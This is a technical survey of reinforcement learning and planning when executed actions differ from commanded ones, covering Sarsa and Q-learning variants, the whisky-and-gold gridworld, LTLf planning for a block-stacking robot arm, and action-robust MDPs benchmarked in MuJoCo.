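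Virtual Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy it is following, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is "off-policy". This undermines a common explanation of the cliff result, that on-policy algorithms adapt to noise and off-policy ones do not.

Empirical Sarsa still settles on the optimum of the surrogate MDP when the replacement is independent of the command, because every command then carries the same risk. When the risk differs between commands, it can choose the wrong one. In the earlier example of three actions worth 1, 0.995 and 0, where only the first command ever misfires, Empirical Sarsa keeps commanding the first action even when the second is the better command.

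Langlois and Everitt include an extreme case, a one-step choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in which the alteration favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always command the action with reward 1, which then runs only about 2 per cent of the time, and they earn −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learns to command the worst action most of the time and earns 0.55. Here the keep condition fails completely, and a table of each action's value when it runs is a poor guide to which action to command.

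Empirical Sarsa sometimes has no stable policy to converge to. In one counterexample, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the run, action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends the run, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The alteration replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with probability 1. Action 3 therefore looks best until the policy always picks it, after which every later choice of action 3 is replaced with action 2 and action 1 looks better. A fixed execution channel does not change abruptly with the policy in this way.

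### Whisky and gold

Unlike in the earlier examples, where trembles were outside the agent's control, the agent in the whisky-and-gold gridworld can cause its own. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed this environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to test whether an agent avoids damaging its own ability to act. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching the gold, which ends the run. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way adds 5 but raises the exploration rate to 0.9. The agent can see whether it has drunk.

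With four actions and uniform replacement, an exploration rate of 0.9 gives a keep probability of 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, so the agent's chosen action is executed about a third of the time. The actions keep their ranking, and heading for the gold is still the best command, but the gap in value between any two actions shrinks to a tenth. Ignoring discounting, the drink increases total reward only if the walk after it is less than five steps longer than the route without it.

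Q-learning cannot learn about the loss from stumbling after the drink if it learns from executed actions. Its target for the step onto the flask assumes that the agent will carry out the best action in every later cell, so it counts the drink's reward of 5 and no later loss. SARSA's targets include the stumbling, so the loss propagates back to the step onto the flask. Leike and colleagues confirmed this difference with Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning. The standard update led the agent to drink, while SARSA's update led it to walk around the flask. To see the difference, they had to turn off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets, which add up the rewards from three real steps before taking a maximum. With those targets on, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the three steps already include some of the stumbling.

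Langlois and Everitt repeated the test on a smaller grid, four cells by two. Uniform stumbling does little harm on such a small grid, so they biased it away from the gold. After the drink, a random action replaces the agent's command 90 per cent of the time. The random action is down or left with probability 0.4 each and up or right with probability 0.1 each. An agent that commands "right" then moves right on 19 per cent of its steps and left on 36 per cent. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still learned to drink, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned not to. For each algorithm, the result was the same in every training run.

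The remedy is to credit the command instead of the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then treat the stumbling as part of how the world responds, and the agent would avoid the flask. The same applies to a robot that can overheat a motor or strain a gripper. A controller that applies Q-learning to a log of its joints' actual movements has no incentive to protect them, but one that learns from its commands does, provided the state records the damage. Learning from executed actions is the better choice when the trembles will be gone once training ends.

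### Preparing for failures before they occur

All of these learners must experience trembles to allow for them, but an agent may not encounter a rare fault until after training. The workshop paper *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by building the possibility of a fault into the update. Its algorithm, Q(κ), learns from ordinary experience but values the next state as if control might be lost there. The parameter κ is the tremble rate, written ε in this report.

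In their test, two controllers steer one vehicle across a ten-by-ten grid. One can move it right or leave it, the other can move it down or leave it, and both together move it diagonally. A fault hits one controller at a time and makes the worst choice available to it. The value of the next state is then

V(s') = (1 − ε) q(s', a₁, a₂) + (ε/2) min_b q(s', b, a₂) + (ε/2) min_b q(s', a₁, b)

where a₁ and a₂ are the best pair of actions. At ε = 0 this is plain Q-learning. Because the minimum comes from the agent's own table, training need not contain a single fault.

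Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering a puddle carries a penalty of 1,000. Plain Q-learning took the shortest path, which runs right past the puddles and takes 10 steps. The learned path grew to 13 steps at ε = 0.01, 15 at 0.1 and 16 at 0.3. The three extra steps at ε = 0.01 are worthwhile because passing a cell where one controller's fault leads into a puddle adds an expected penalty of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

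After 50,000 training episodes, Q(κ) earned more under attack than Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA (a variant that averages over the next action). SARSA was also cautious, but because of its own exploration rate, which stayed at 0.1 however rare the faults were. Q(κ) does need a rough estimate of the fault rate. When trained for a rate of 0.01, it remained the best of the group up to a true rate of 0.05, and when trained for 0.1, it was the best at 0.1 and 0.2.

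### Noise added to recorded actions

Noise in the actions can also help a learner. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. Its network may assign values that are far too high to actions outside that set, and the agent cannot try those actions to correct the errors. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, Oh and Lee (2025) add noise to a recorded action a to get a nearby action a'. They then train the network to give a' the target value of a, minus the squared distance between a and a'.

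They prove that this solves a different problem exactly, which they call the noisy action MDP. It has a natural reading as an execution channel. Commanding a' runs some recorded action a with probability

G(a | s, a') = p(a | s) N(a' | a) / Σ_c p(c | s) N(a' | c)

where p(a | s) is the share of a among the recorded actions in s, and N(a' | a) is the probability (or density) with which the noise turns a into a'. The agent gets the reward of a, less the squared distance. Suppose the record holds the actions −1 and 1 equally often, with rewards 0 and 1. Commanding 0 in a one-step problem runs either of them with equal probability and is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, less than both recorded rewards. An untried action between two known ones thus gets a low value instead of an arbitrary one. The channel breaks the keep condition, since a command that is not in the record never runs, but the theorem does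 not need that condition.

On 18 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, the noise raised the average normalized score of an existing algorithm, IQL, from 72.9 to 79.6 and increased training time by 9 per cent. On a dataset from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the share of random actions to which the IQL network assigned a higher value than the recorded action fell from 36 to 4 per cent. Too little noise leaves gaps in the data, and too much makes the noisy problem too different from the real one. The best noise level was high for datasets with little variety and low for varied ones. The noise is a training technique, so these gains are not evidence that the policies would perform well with unreliable motors.

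### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The convergence proofs above concern tables, whose entries can always change, but a neural network can gradually lose its ability to fit new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested whether noise makes this loss worse. They trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, for a million steps on three simulated tasks (a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a running two-legged walker), with Gaussian noise on either the actions or the observations. To measure plasticity, they shifted the network's own outputs by random amounts and recorded what fraction of the resulting error it could remove in a fixed number of training steps.

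They note that a task with action noise is still an MDP, with altered transitions, while observation noise hides the state and so creates a harder kind of problem. The scores fit this distinction, since even mild observation noise sharply lowered them for the humanoid and the quadruped, while action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels. But the two noise scales are not directly comparable, so the difference may partly reflect the units.

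The main test used resets, which restore plasticity by reinitialising the networks every 200,000 steps. If noise does harm by reducing plasticity, resets should help more as the noise increases. They did under observation noise. Under action noise, agents with resets beat the unmodified algorithm on average at every level, but their lead did not grow. Low plasticity was associated with failure in roughly the same way as under observation noise only at the highest level of action noise, a standard deviation of 0.3. On the easier walker task, observation noise even seemed to preserve plasticity.

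The evidence that trembles in particular gradually reduce a network's ability to learn is therefore weak so far. Bordne and Biedenkapp describe their action noise as unrealistically high. It also disturbs every step slightly, whereas a failing motor would cause large disturbances at a few steps.

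## A robot arm that sometimes moves the wrong block

The agents in the last section learned about trembles from experience, but a planner given the whole execution channel can prepare for them before the robot moves. Yu and colleagues do this for a robot arm that builds an arch. All the blocks start in storage, and each command moves one block to one location or does nothing. When commanded to move a block, the arm may pick up a different one or put the block in the wrong place, with known probabilities that depend on the current arrangement, but the command to do nothing never fails.

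This problem has a goal instead of rewards. The goal is a statement about the entire run, and the planner maximises the probability that the run satisfies it.

### A goal about the whole run

The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). A trace lists which basic facts hold at each step of a run, such as "the left support is in place". LTLf combines these facts with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time: "next", "until", "eventually" (at some step) and "always" (at every step). Wells, Kingston and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains*, use a goal that amounts to this:

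eventually (top) and always (if top, then left and right)

At some step a block must be on top, and both supports must be in place whenever one is there. An arm that sets the top block down too early has failed, even if it later repairs the arch.

A state in the block problem describes only the current arrangement of blocks, which isn't enough to tell whether a run has already failed, because that depends on earlier steps. The planner therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one step at a time and keeps only the history needed to evaluate the formula. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton. The one for the arch needs three states. It stays in "waiting" until a block is on top, then moves to "done" if both supports are there and to "failed" if not. It can never leave "failed", and the run counts as a success once it reaches "done".

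### From the error table to a plan

The planner starts from an error table, the arm's execution channel G(b | s, a). In the simpler of the two settings that Yu and colleagues study, each action has one fixed result, so adding up entries of G gives the transition probabilities of the perturbed MDP.

Next, the planner pairs every arrangement with every state of the automaton. When the arm acts, the arrangement changes with the probabilities just computed, and the automaton changes state according to the facts it reads. This "product" is an ordinary MDP, because each pair contains all the history that the goal depends on.

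Value iteration then finds the best plan. Pairs in which the automaton has reached "done" get the value 1, and all others start at 0. Each pass replaces the value of every unfinished pair x with

V(x) = max_a Σ_b G(b | s, a) V(x_b)

where s is the arrangement in x and x_b is the pair that follows when b runs. There is no discount factor, so the values rise towards the highest achievable probability of success.

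As an example, take the error vector (0.9, 0.04, 0.06) from Yu and colleagues and apply it to the last two moves of an arch. In state A, only the left support stands. The command to place the right support works with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.04. With probability 0.06, the arm grabs the top block instead and sets it down too early, which breaks the formula. In state B, both supports stand. The command to place the top block works with probability 0.9, does nothing with probability 0.04, and takes the right support away with probability 0.06. The equations are

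V(A) = 0.9 V(B) + 0.04 V(A) + 0.06 × 0

V(B) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.04 V(B) + 0.06 V(A)

and their solution is V(A) = 0.934 and V(B) = 0.996. Doing nothing only causes a delay, so the arm gets safely from A to B with probability 0.9/0.96 = 0.9375.

Without the "always" condition, both values would be 1, because the arm could take the top block off and try again. If a robot can undo every mistake and has no deadline, trembles slow it down but do not lower its chance of success.

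### A co-worker who may interfere

In the second setting, a human shares the workspace and can move blocks after each of the arm's actions. The probabilities of the human's moves are unknown, so the planner plans for the worst case. Treating the trembles the same way would be far too pessimistic. If an adversary could choose every command's outcome from the error table, it would make the arm set the top block down early on the first attempt, and V(A) would be 0.

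Set-valued transitions keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. They come from Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2007), in *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty*, where "risk" has known probabilities and "Knightian uncertainty" has none. A command leads with known probability to a set of states, and an opponent picks one state from the set. In the arch problem, every action b that the arm might carry out has its own set F(s, b), which contains each arrangement the human could leave behind afterwards. The Bellman equation becomes

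V(s) = max_a Σ_b G(b | s, a) min_{s' ∈ F(s, b)} V(s')

Here s is the arrangement together with the automaton's state. The human sees what the arm actually did and picks the worst arrangement available. The arm chooses the command with the best average over these worst cases, weighted by the error table.

The minimum can go inside the sum because the human's choice from one set does not restrict the choice from another. This takes less computation than a general robust MDP, where each pass has to find the worst probability distribution for every state and command. Here, each pass only has to find the smallest number in each of a few lists.

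Suppose the co-worker can remove the right support immediately after the arm places it. With no limit on these removals, V(A) is 0, because the arm has to keep repeating the command and will eventually grab the top block. If the co-worker can do this at most K times, V(A) is 0.934 × 0.9375^K, which is 0.875 for one removal, 0.77 for three and 0.49 for ten. Each removal lowers the chance of satisfying the formula only by exposing the arm to its own trembles again.

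Yu and colleagues impose such a limit and store the number of human moves so far in the state. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) object to fixed limits. If the limit is 30, the robot behaves after the 30th intervention as if the human will never interfere again, although the first 30 interventions suggest that more will follow. In one of their alternatives, there is a chance at each state that the human stops interfering for good. They set this chance to 5 per cent in their benchmarks, and applying it after each removal in the example above gives V(A) = 0.40.

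The model is a stochastic game in which both players choose their moves and can tremble. In a game of tic-tac-toe between a real arm and a person, the arm's best strategy used both players' trembles. When trying to win, the arm placed markers near crowded cells, where a slip had fewer empty cells to land in. To stop the human from winning, it kept as many cells as possible open around the human's best next move, which made the human more likely to miss.

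Wells and colleagues instead give every human move a fixed probability, so the arm's plan can rely on help as well as guard against interference. In one run, the arm picked up the top block first because the human was likely to place a missing support, and its chance of success was 80 per cent. A worst-case planner that required certain success would find no acceptable plan there. The 80 per cent figure holds only if the model of the human is right.

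### Running times and success rates

Yu and colleagues computed plans for two to six blocks on a laptop. Six was the largest number in earlier work. For five blocks, they varied the limit on human moves:

| Human moves allowed | States | Seconds to build the model | Seconds to compute the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,724 | 3.2 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 2,586 | 7.0 | 132.4 |
| 8 | 3,879 | 15.8 | 347.0 |

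Each extra human move adds 431 states. From the first row to the last, the number of states slightly more than doubles, but planning time grows more than sevenfold. The program keeps the models this small by discarding impossible arrangements, such as one block in two places. For five blocks, the encoding would otherwise allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

They report no success probabilities for these plans, though these might not have been informative. The goals specify only where the blocks must end up, and the human eventually runs out of moves. If the arm can always return a misplaced block to storage, the best plan succeeds with probability 1 at any tremble rate that lets each command work some of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the computation is feasible, but not how much trembles reduce the chance of success.

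Two later papers have tasks in which some mistakes are final. In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot has to keep visiting three regions of a hexagonal map forever without ever hitting an obstacle. Its forward command works with probability 0.8, its backward command with probability 0.7 and its turns with probability 0.9. Even a correct forward move can end in either of two cells, depending on exactly where the robot stood. The plan guarantees success with probability 0.85, and the robot succeeded in 868 of 1,000 simulated runs. The simulations chose among the possible end cells at random and drew trembles from the planner's own probabilities, so they check the calculation but don't test the worst case or whether those probabilities are accurate.

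*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that carries goods between warehouses on a limited battery. In the worked example, a command succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the vehicle to the warehouse numbered one lower, while a human may redirect it to a third. On networks of 4 to 16 warehouses, the plans guarantee delivery with probabilities between 0.80 and 0.88, and the battery never runs out whatever the human does. Planning took from 0.2 seconds to just over three minutes.

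### Wrong instructions and faulty execution

Yu and colleagues contrast their arm's wrong instructions with older work on noisy effectors, which carry out correct instructions incorrectly. Wells and colleagues use "trembling-hand phenomenon" for mechanical imprecision, which is an execution error, but they arrive at the same kind of MDP. The optimal plan is also the same for both kinds of error if the transition probabilities are the same and the goal depends only on the arrangement of the blocks.

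With a human present, the order of events can make a difference. The Bellman equation above assumes that the human responds after the tremble. If a motor fault strikes after the human has committed to a response h, the minimum moves outside the sum:

V(s) = max_a min_h Σ_b G(b | s, a) V(s_{b,h})

where s_{b,h} is the state that results from b and h together. The arm never does worse under this order, because the human knows less. Suppose a block lands on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, and the human can spoil only one side. A human who waits to see where it lands always spoils the right one, so the arm never succeeds. A human who has to commit first spoils the left side, and the arm succeeds one time in ten.

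The two errors can also have different outcomes. A wrong instruction always produces the result of some available action, but a faulty gripper can drop a block on the floor, where no command would have put it. The errors also need different fixes, since a software check can catch a wrong instruction before the arm moves.

All of this holds whether or not the tremble originates in the agent. Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the same set-valued model to actuation noise and drift, which are errors of execution.

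### When the error table is wrong

The minimum in the Bellman equation protects the plan against anything the human can do within the stated sets, but not against errors in G. In the example without a co-worker, suppose the keep probability of 0.9 is right but the split between the two kinds of tremble is wrong. V(A) would be 1 if every tremble did nothing, and 0.89 if every tremble were the harmful one. The planner's figure of 0.934 depends on the split between 0.04 and 0.06, which is hard to measure. Estimating a probability of 0.06 to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 2,200 trials of one command in one arrangement. In practice an engineer would have to pool trials from many arrangements and assume that the error rates are similar across them.

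A wrong table can also lead to the wrong plan. Suppose the arm has a second command for placing the right support, which the table lists as (0.88, 0.07, 0.05). According to the table, this command gets from A to B with probability 0.88/0.93 = 0.946, so the planner chooses it over the original command, whose probability is 0.9375. If the second command's true vector is (0.88, 0.05, 0.07), its probability is 0.926, so the planner has chosen the worse command and overstated its chance of success.

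The coupling argument from the slippery grid also applies to a task that ends within T commands. If every row of the table is within total variation distance δ of the truth, a fixed plan's true success probability differs from the calculated one by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ. With δ = 0.01 and 20 commands, this bound is about 0.18, so if the calculated probability is 0.93, the true one is at least about 0.75. The bound approaches 1 as T grows, so it is useless for tasks with no limit on the number of commands.

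An engineer who trusts the tremble rate but not the split can plan for adversarial trembles. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed probability of success from 0.934 to 0.89.

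## Simulated robots trained against worst-case trembles

The adversary at the end of the last section could only pick from the mistakes in the error table. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor let it pick any action the robot has, and they define two versions of the problem. In the first, the adversary occasionally takes over for a step, like a person shoving the robot. In the second, it supplies a small part of every action, like a load the robot has to drag. Only the first is a tremble in the strict sense, and it also has the stronger theory.

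### An adversary that sometimes takes over

The first version is the probabilistic action-robust MDP. At each step, the environment executes the agent's action with probability 1 − ε and the adversary's action with probability ε. The adversary chooses actions that minimize the agent's return, given the agent's policy.

Let V(s') be the worst-case value of each later state, and let q(s, b) again be the worth of executing b:

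q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, b) V(s')

If the agent commands a and the adversary has b ready, the step is worth (1 − ε) q(s, a) + ε q(s, b). The agent picks a to make this sum large, and the adversary picks b to make it small. Since a appears only in the first term and b only in the second, the two choices separate:

V(s) = (1 − ε) max_a q(s, a) + ε min_b q(s, b)

This is the equation that moved the crossover on the ledge to 0.2 per cent. Value iteration solves it as before.

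The agent's best action is the same whatever the adversary has prepared, so the agent would gain nothing from knowing b in advance, and it makes no difference which player commits first. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a random choice would earn an average of several q values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Random play is often necessary in games where each player's best move depends on the other's, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player with a fixed move loses to anyone who knows it.

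### A blend of two actions

The second version, the noisy action-robust MDP, needs continuous actions such as motor torques. The agent commands a, the adversary chooses b, and the robot executes (1 − ε)a + εb. ε is the adversary's share of every action, not a probability.

The two choices no longer separate, since a and b both enter the same action. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a one-state problem in which actions lie between −1 and 1 and executing x earns x². Take ε = 0.1. An agent that always commands 1 meets an adversary that always plays −1, so the robot executes 0.8 and earns 0.64. Suppose instead that the agent commands 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected reward is then

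(1 − ε)² + ε²b²

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, and the agent earns 0.81. No deterministic policy achieves this.

The agent gains only because the adversary chooses b without seeing the coin flip. An adversary that saw each command could always push the other way, and the reward would drop back to 0.64. Dry friction resembles this second adversary because it opposes whatever motion occurs.

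Whether a policy needs to randomize also depends on the shape of the reward. The function x² rewards extremes. If an action's value is instead a concave function of the action (one that curves downward everywhere), mixing two commands never does better than commanding their average, so a deterministic policy is enough.

### What the worst-case value guarantees

Tessler and colleagues prove that the first version is a special case of a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set contains the transition models

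(1 − ε)P + εP^π

where P^π is the result of letting some policy π choose the actions. Each model thus has the transitions of Shani and colleagues' surrogate MDP, with π in place of their fixed exploration policy, and the rewards have the same form. (The same π has to appear in both. An adversary that could pair the reward of one action with the destination of another would be stronger than the one in the game.)

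The guarantee also covers every execution channel that meets the keep condition, which requires running a with probability at least 1 − ε. The rest of the channel's behaviour amounts to a replacement drawn with probability ε, and no replacement is worth less than min_b q(s, b), so a policy with a worst-case value of 80 earns at least 80 on average under any such channel. Trembles may depend on the past as long as the chance of one at each step, given everything before it, never exceeds ε, a condition that excludes a jammed motor.

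The result does not extend to models outside the set. If a patch of oil carries a robot two cells forward, but none of the robot's actions moves it more than one, no value of ε puts the oil patch in the set. A heavier robot is also outside the set, because the extra mass changes the effect of every action on every step. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and present it as a trade-off for convenience. The designer of a robust MDP normally has to list the possible masses or frictions, whereas their method needs a single number.

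A command that stops working altogether also falls outside the set, because its keep probability is zero. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this kind of failure in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. One adversary replaced the player's chosen move with another legal move or no move, and a second removed moves from the player's options. Both learned their attacks with the same training budget. The player's average result was −0.02 without an attack, −0.24 under replacement and −1.01 under removal.

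### Commands that a robot never executes exactly

Gaussian noise alters every torque command, so the tremble rate is 1 and the keep condition fails however small the noise is, even for an excellent motor that is off by only a thousandth of its range. For continuous actions, the condition has to limit the size of the error instead of its frequency.

Size alone is not enough, because a tiny error could still matter a great deal. Suppose that changing an action by one unit never changes its worth, assuming optimal play afterward, by more than L. If every executed action is within Δ of the commanded one, each step costs at most LΔ, and the optimal policy for perfect execution loses at most

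LΔ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, L = 2 and Δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, but for a single motor its average size, about 0.8 standard deviations, can replace Δ. In the blend, a one-dimensional action between −1 and 1 moves by at most 2ε, so the bound is 2εL/(1 − γ).

The number L has the same role here as the drop beside the ledge had on the grid. It tends to be modest when rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the action. If a slightly weaker push makes a foot hit a step instead of clearing it, L becomes very large and the bound is useless. Tessler and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are continuous in the action, and their learning rule for neural networks also needs bounded slopes.

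The keep condition still suits a robot with continuous actions if its motors are accurate on most steps and something disturbs it on the rest. Benchmarks do not always separate the two cases. Robust-Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor*, part of a library for testing robust agents, adds Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift to the action at fixed intervals. With an interval of ten steps, nine commands in ten run exactly and the tenth always changes. The errors therefore satisfy the keep condition on average over time but not at every step. The example code also adds the same random number to every joint, whereas independent motors would err separately.

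### Searching for the worst-case policy

Value iteration would solve the first version, but Tessler and colleagues concentrate on policy iteration because it is closer to how neural networks learn. Each round has two stages:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best response. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Let the adversary switch, in every state, to the action with the lowest q.

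The second stage only requires taking a minimum in each state, again because the two players' choices can be optimized separately. In most two-player games, it would require solving a small game for each one.

The ledge and the detour illustrate the procedure at ε = 0.005. At first the adversary always plays "stay", so trembles on the ledge are harmless, and the agent chooses the ledge, which takes 10.05 steps on average. The adversary then switches to "right" on the ledge, which raises the average there to 15.08 steps. In the second round the agent switches to the detour, which takes 12.06 steps on average, and neither side changes again.

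The first round's estimate of 10.05 steps was too optimistic, as estimates always are before the procedure converges. Until then, the agent is responding to an adversary that is not yet the worst one, so the computed value approaches the true worst-case value from above. If an engineer stops early, the robot may therefore perform worse than the computed value.

A softer version moves the adversary only part of the way. Its new policy is a mixture of the old one, with weight 1 − η, and the minimising one, with weight η. On the ledge with η = 0.1, the agent switches to the detour after five updates, once the adversary plays "right" on about 41 per cent of trembles. For discounted problems, the distance to the true worst-case value shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

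1 − η + γη

With γ = 0.99, halving the error can take 69 rounds at η = 1 and 693 at η = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate errors better, by analogy with a similar single-agent method, but they leave the error analysis to future work.

Neither version properly extends to the blend, whose second stage requires solving a small game with random strategies. The paper still uses the soft version there and describes it as a heuristic.

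### Training against an adversary in MuJoCo

The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to run, hop or balance. The starting point was DDPG, an algorithm that trains two neural networks: an actor that outputs an action and a critic that estimates the action's worth. Tessler and colleagues added a third network for the adversary. The actor adjusts its output to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary adjusts its own to lower it. For the first version, the critic learns from the target

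r + γ [ (1 − ε) q(s', a') + ε q(s', b') ]

where a' and b' are the actor's and the adversary's actions in the next state. This is the worst-case Bellman equation with networks in place of the maximum and minimum.

They tuned the method on Hopper alone, trying ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with five training runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run. The first version did best with ε between 0.1 and 0.15. The blend showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could change the results radically. They then used ε = 0.1 for both on the other tasks. For the first version, they updated the actor ten times for each update of the adversary.

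The tests were milder than the training. In one, a random action replaced the chosen one with a set probability, to represent abrupt disturbances. In the other, the robot's mass differed from its training value. Both versions scored higher than plain DDPG in most tasks. Neither version outscored the other on every task, although the first scored higher on Hopper.

A heavier body lies outside the first version's uncertainty set, so the equivalence with robust MDPs cannot explain the gain in the mass test. The gain is an experimental finding and might not hold for another body or a larger change.

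On InvertedPendulum, where the robot balances a pole, the first version did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance. In a related test, giving the adversary more updates per round than the actor lowered the scores, which also suggests that the adversary can be too strong. In theory, it should not matter which of them gets more updates, since the order of maximum and minimum is irrelevant. The actor also received fewer updates in that test, so the adversary's strength may not be the only cause.

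### A worst case without a trained adversary

Training a second player costs time and can destabilise learning. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without one. In their action-adversarial MDP, the robot executes a + u, where no component of the perturbation u may exceed a limit Δ. For a fixed policy π, the worth of an executed action then satisfies

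q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) min_u E_a' [ q(s', a' + u) ]

where a' is drawn from π. The minimum assumes the most harmful allowed perturbation at every later step. To find it, the program follows the critic's slope downhill for 15 to 20 small steps within the allowed range.

Nie and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the policy's value against its worst adversary, and that policy updates never lower that value in any state. Their final theorem is that the process reaches the optimal policy, but the last step of the proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is not generally valid. For example, if executing x earns x² and Δ is 0.2, a fixed command guarantees 0.64, but an agent that could respond to the perturbation would guarantee 1. The proof works if the maximum over policies stays outside the minimum.

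The practical algorithm, OA-TD3, builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG. It trains two critics, one ordinary and one worst-case, and updates the actor with a weighted mixture of their update directions. When the two directions conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other. The worst-case critic therefore only partly determines the policy, and the convergence theorem does not cover the mixture.

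The extra search slows training. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours to train, compared with 1.87 for TD3 over the same number of steps. However, OA-TD3 reached TD3's final score in fewer steps, after 2.70 hours.

### Does robust training help when nothing trembles?

Tessler and colleagues report that both of their versions also beat DDPG in most tasks when there was no disturbance. They suggest that robust training acts as regularisation, which keeps the network from relying on fragile solutions.

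No policy can beat the nominal optimum when there are no trembles, so this effect could not appear in an exact solution, and any gain must come from how the networks learn.

In one experiment, they let the actor collect its experience undisturbed and used the adversary only in the updates. The blend kept most of its gain, but the first version lost its gain, so those agents needed to experience the adversary's actions. The first version also outperformed DDPG when it had no other source of exploration noise. Its adversary plausibly helped partly by forcing the robot into situations it would not otherwise have reached.

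Nie and colleagues later compared the methods on four tasks. They ran both versions from 2019 and reported the higher of the two scores for each entry. The strongest attack in their tests used a worst-case critic trained separately against each finished policy. The limit Δ was 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 0.2 for the other three tasks, with actions scaled between −1 and 1.

| Task | Condition | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | OA-TD3 |
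|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | no perturbation | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 |
| Ant | strongest attack | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | no perturbation | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2d | strongest attack | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | no perturbation | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper | strongest attack | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | no perturbation | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
| HalfCheetah | strongest attack | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

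Without perturbation, TD3 outscored the 2019 methods on every task, and its scores on Ant and HalfCheetah were more than six times as high. It also outscored them on those two tasks under the strongest attack. So the 2019 methods' advantage over DDPG does not extend to TD3, a better ordinary algorithm. Some of the gap may be due to tuning, since Nie and colleagues ran the 2019 methods as competitors to their own method, which they tuned for each task.

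Without perturbation, OA-TD3 beat TD3 on all four tasks, which supports the narrower claim that some kinds of robust training can improve ordinary performance. Training TD3 with random action noise helped less dependably, raising its score on HalfCheetah from 9,745 to 11,167 but slightly lowering it on the other three tasks.

The table also shows that even OA-TD3 lost between 54 and 75 per cent of its score under the strongest attack, and its lead over the 2019 methods on Walker2d and Hopper is within the reported errors. Random perturbations of the same size lowered OA-TD3's score by less than 10 per cent on every task, and lowered ordinary TD3's by more than 10 per cent only on Hopper. An engineer whose motors err at random may therefore not need to train against worst-case perturbations.

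### Motors that stay weak or strong

A worn actuator's errors rarely vary at random from one moment to the next. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) simulated a persistent fault by multiplying the torque at each joint by a factor that stayed fixed for a whole episode. The factor was between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. To find a harmful combination of factors, they evolved candidate faults over 30 generations, keeping those that lowered the robot's reward most.

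Such a fault changes nearly every command, so it violates the keep condition. A limit on the size of the error handles it better. If commands lie between −1 and 1, a 30 per cent fault changes a command by at most 0.3, so a true worst-case guarantee for Δ = 0.3 would cover it.

None of the policies Ayabe and colleagues tested had such a guarantee. They compared three offline algorithms, which learned from recordings of expert policies, with three online algorithms, which learned by acting in the simulator. The scores are averages over each group.

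| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

On HalfCheetah, the offline policies scored higher than the online policies until the worst fault, when the offline policies lost 94 per cent of their reward and the online policies lost 42 per cent. On Hopper, the rewards of both groups collapsed, so training online in the simulator does not always protect a policy against faults.

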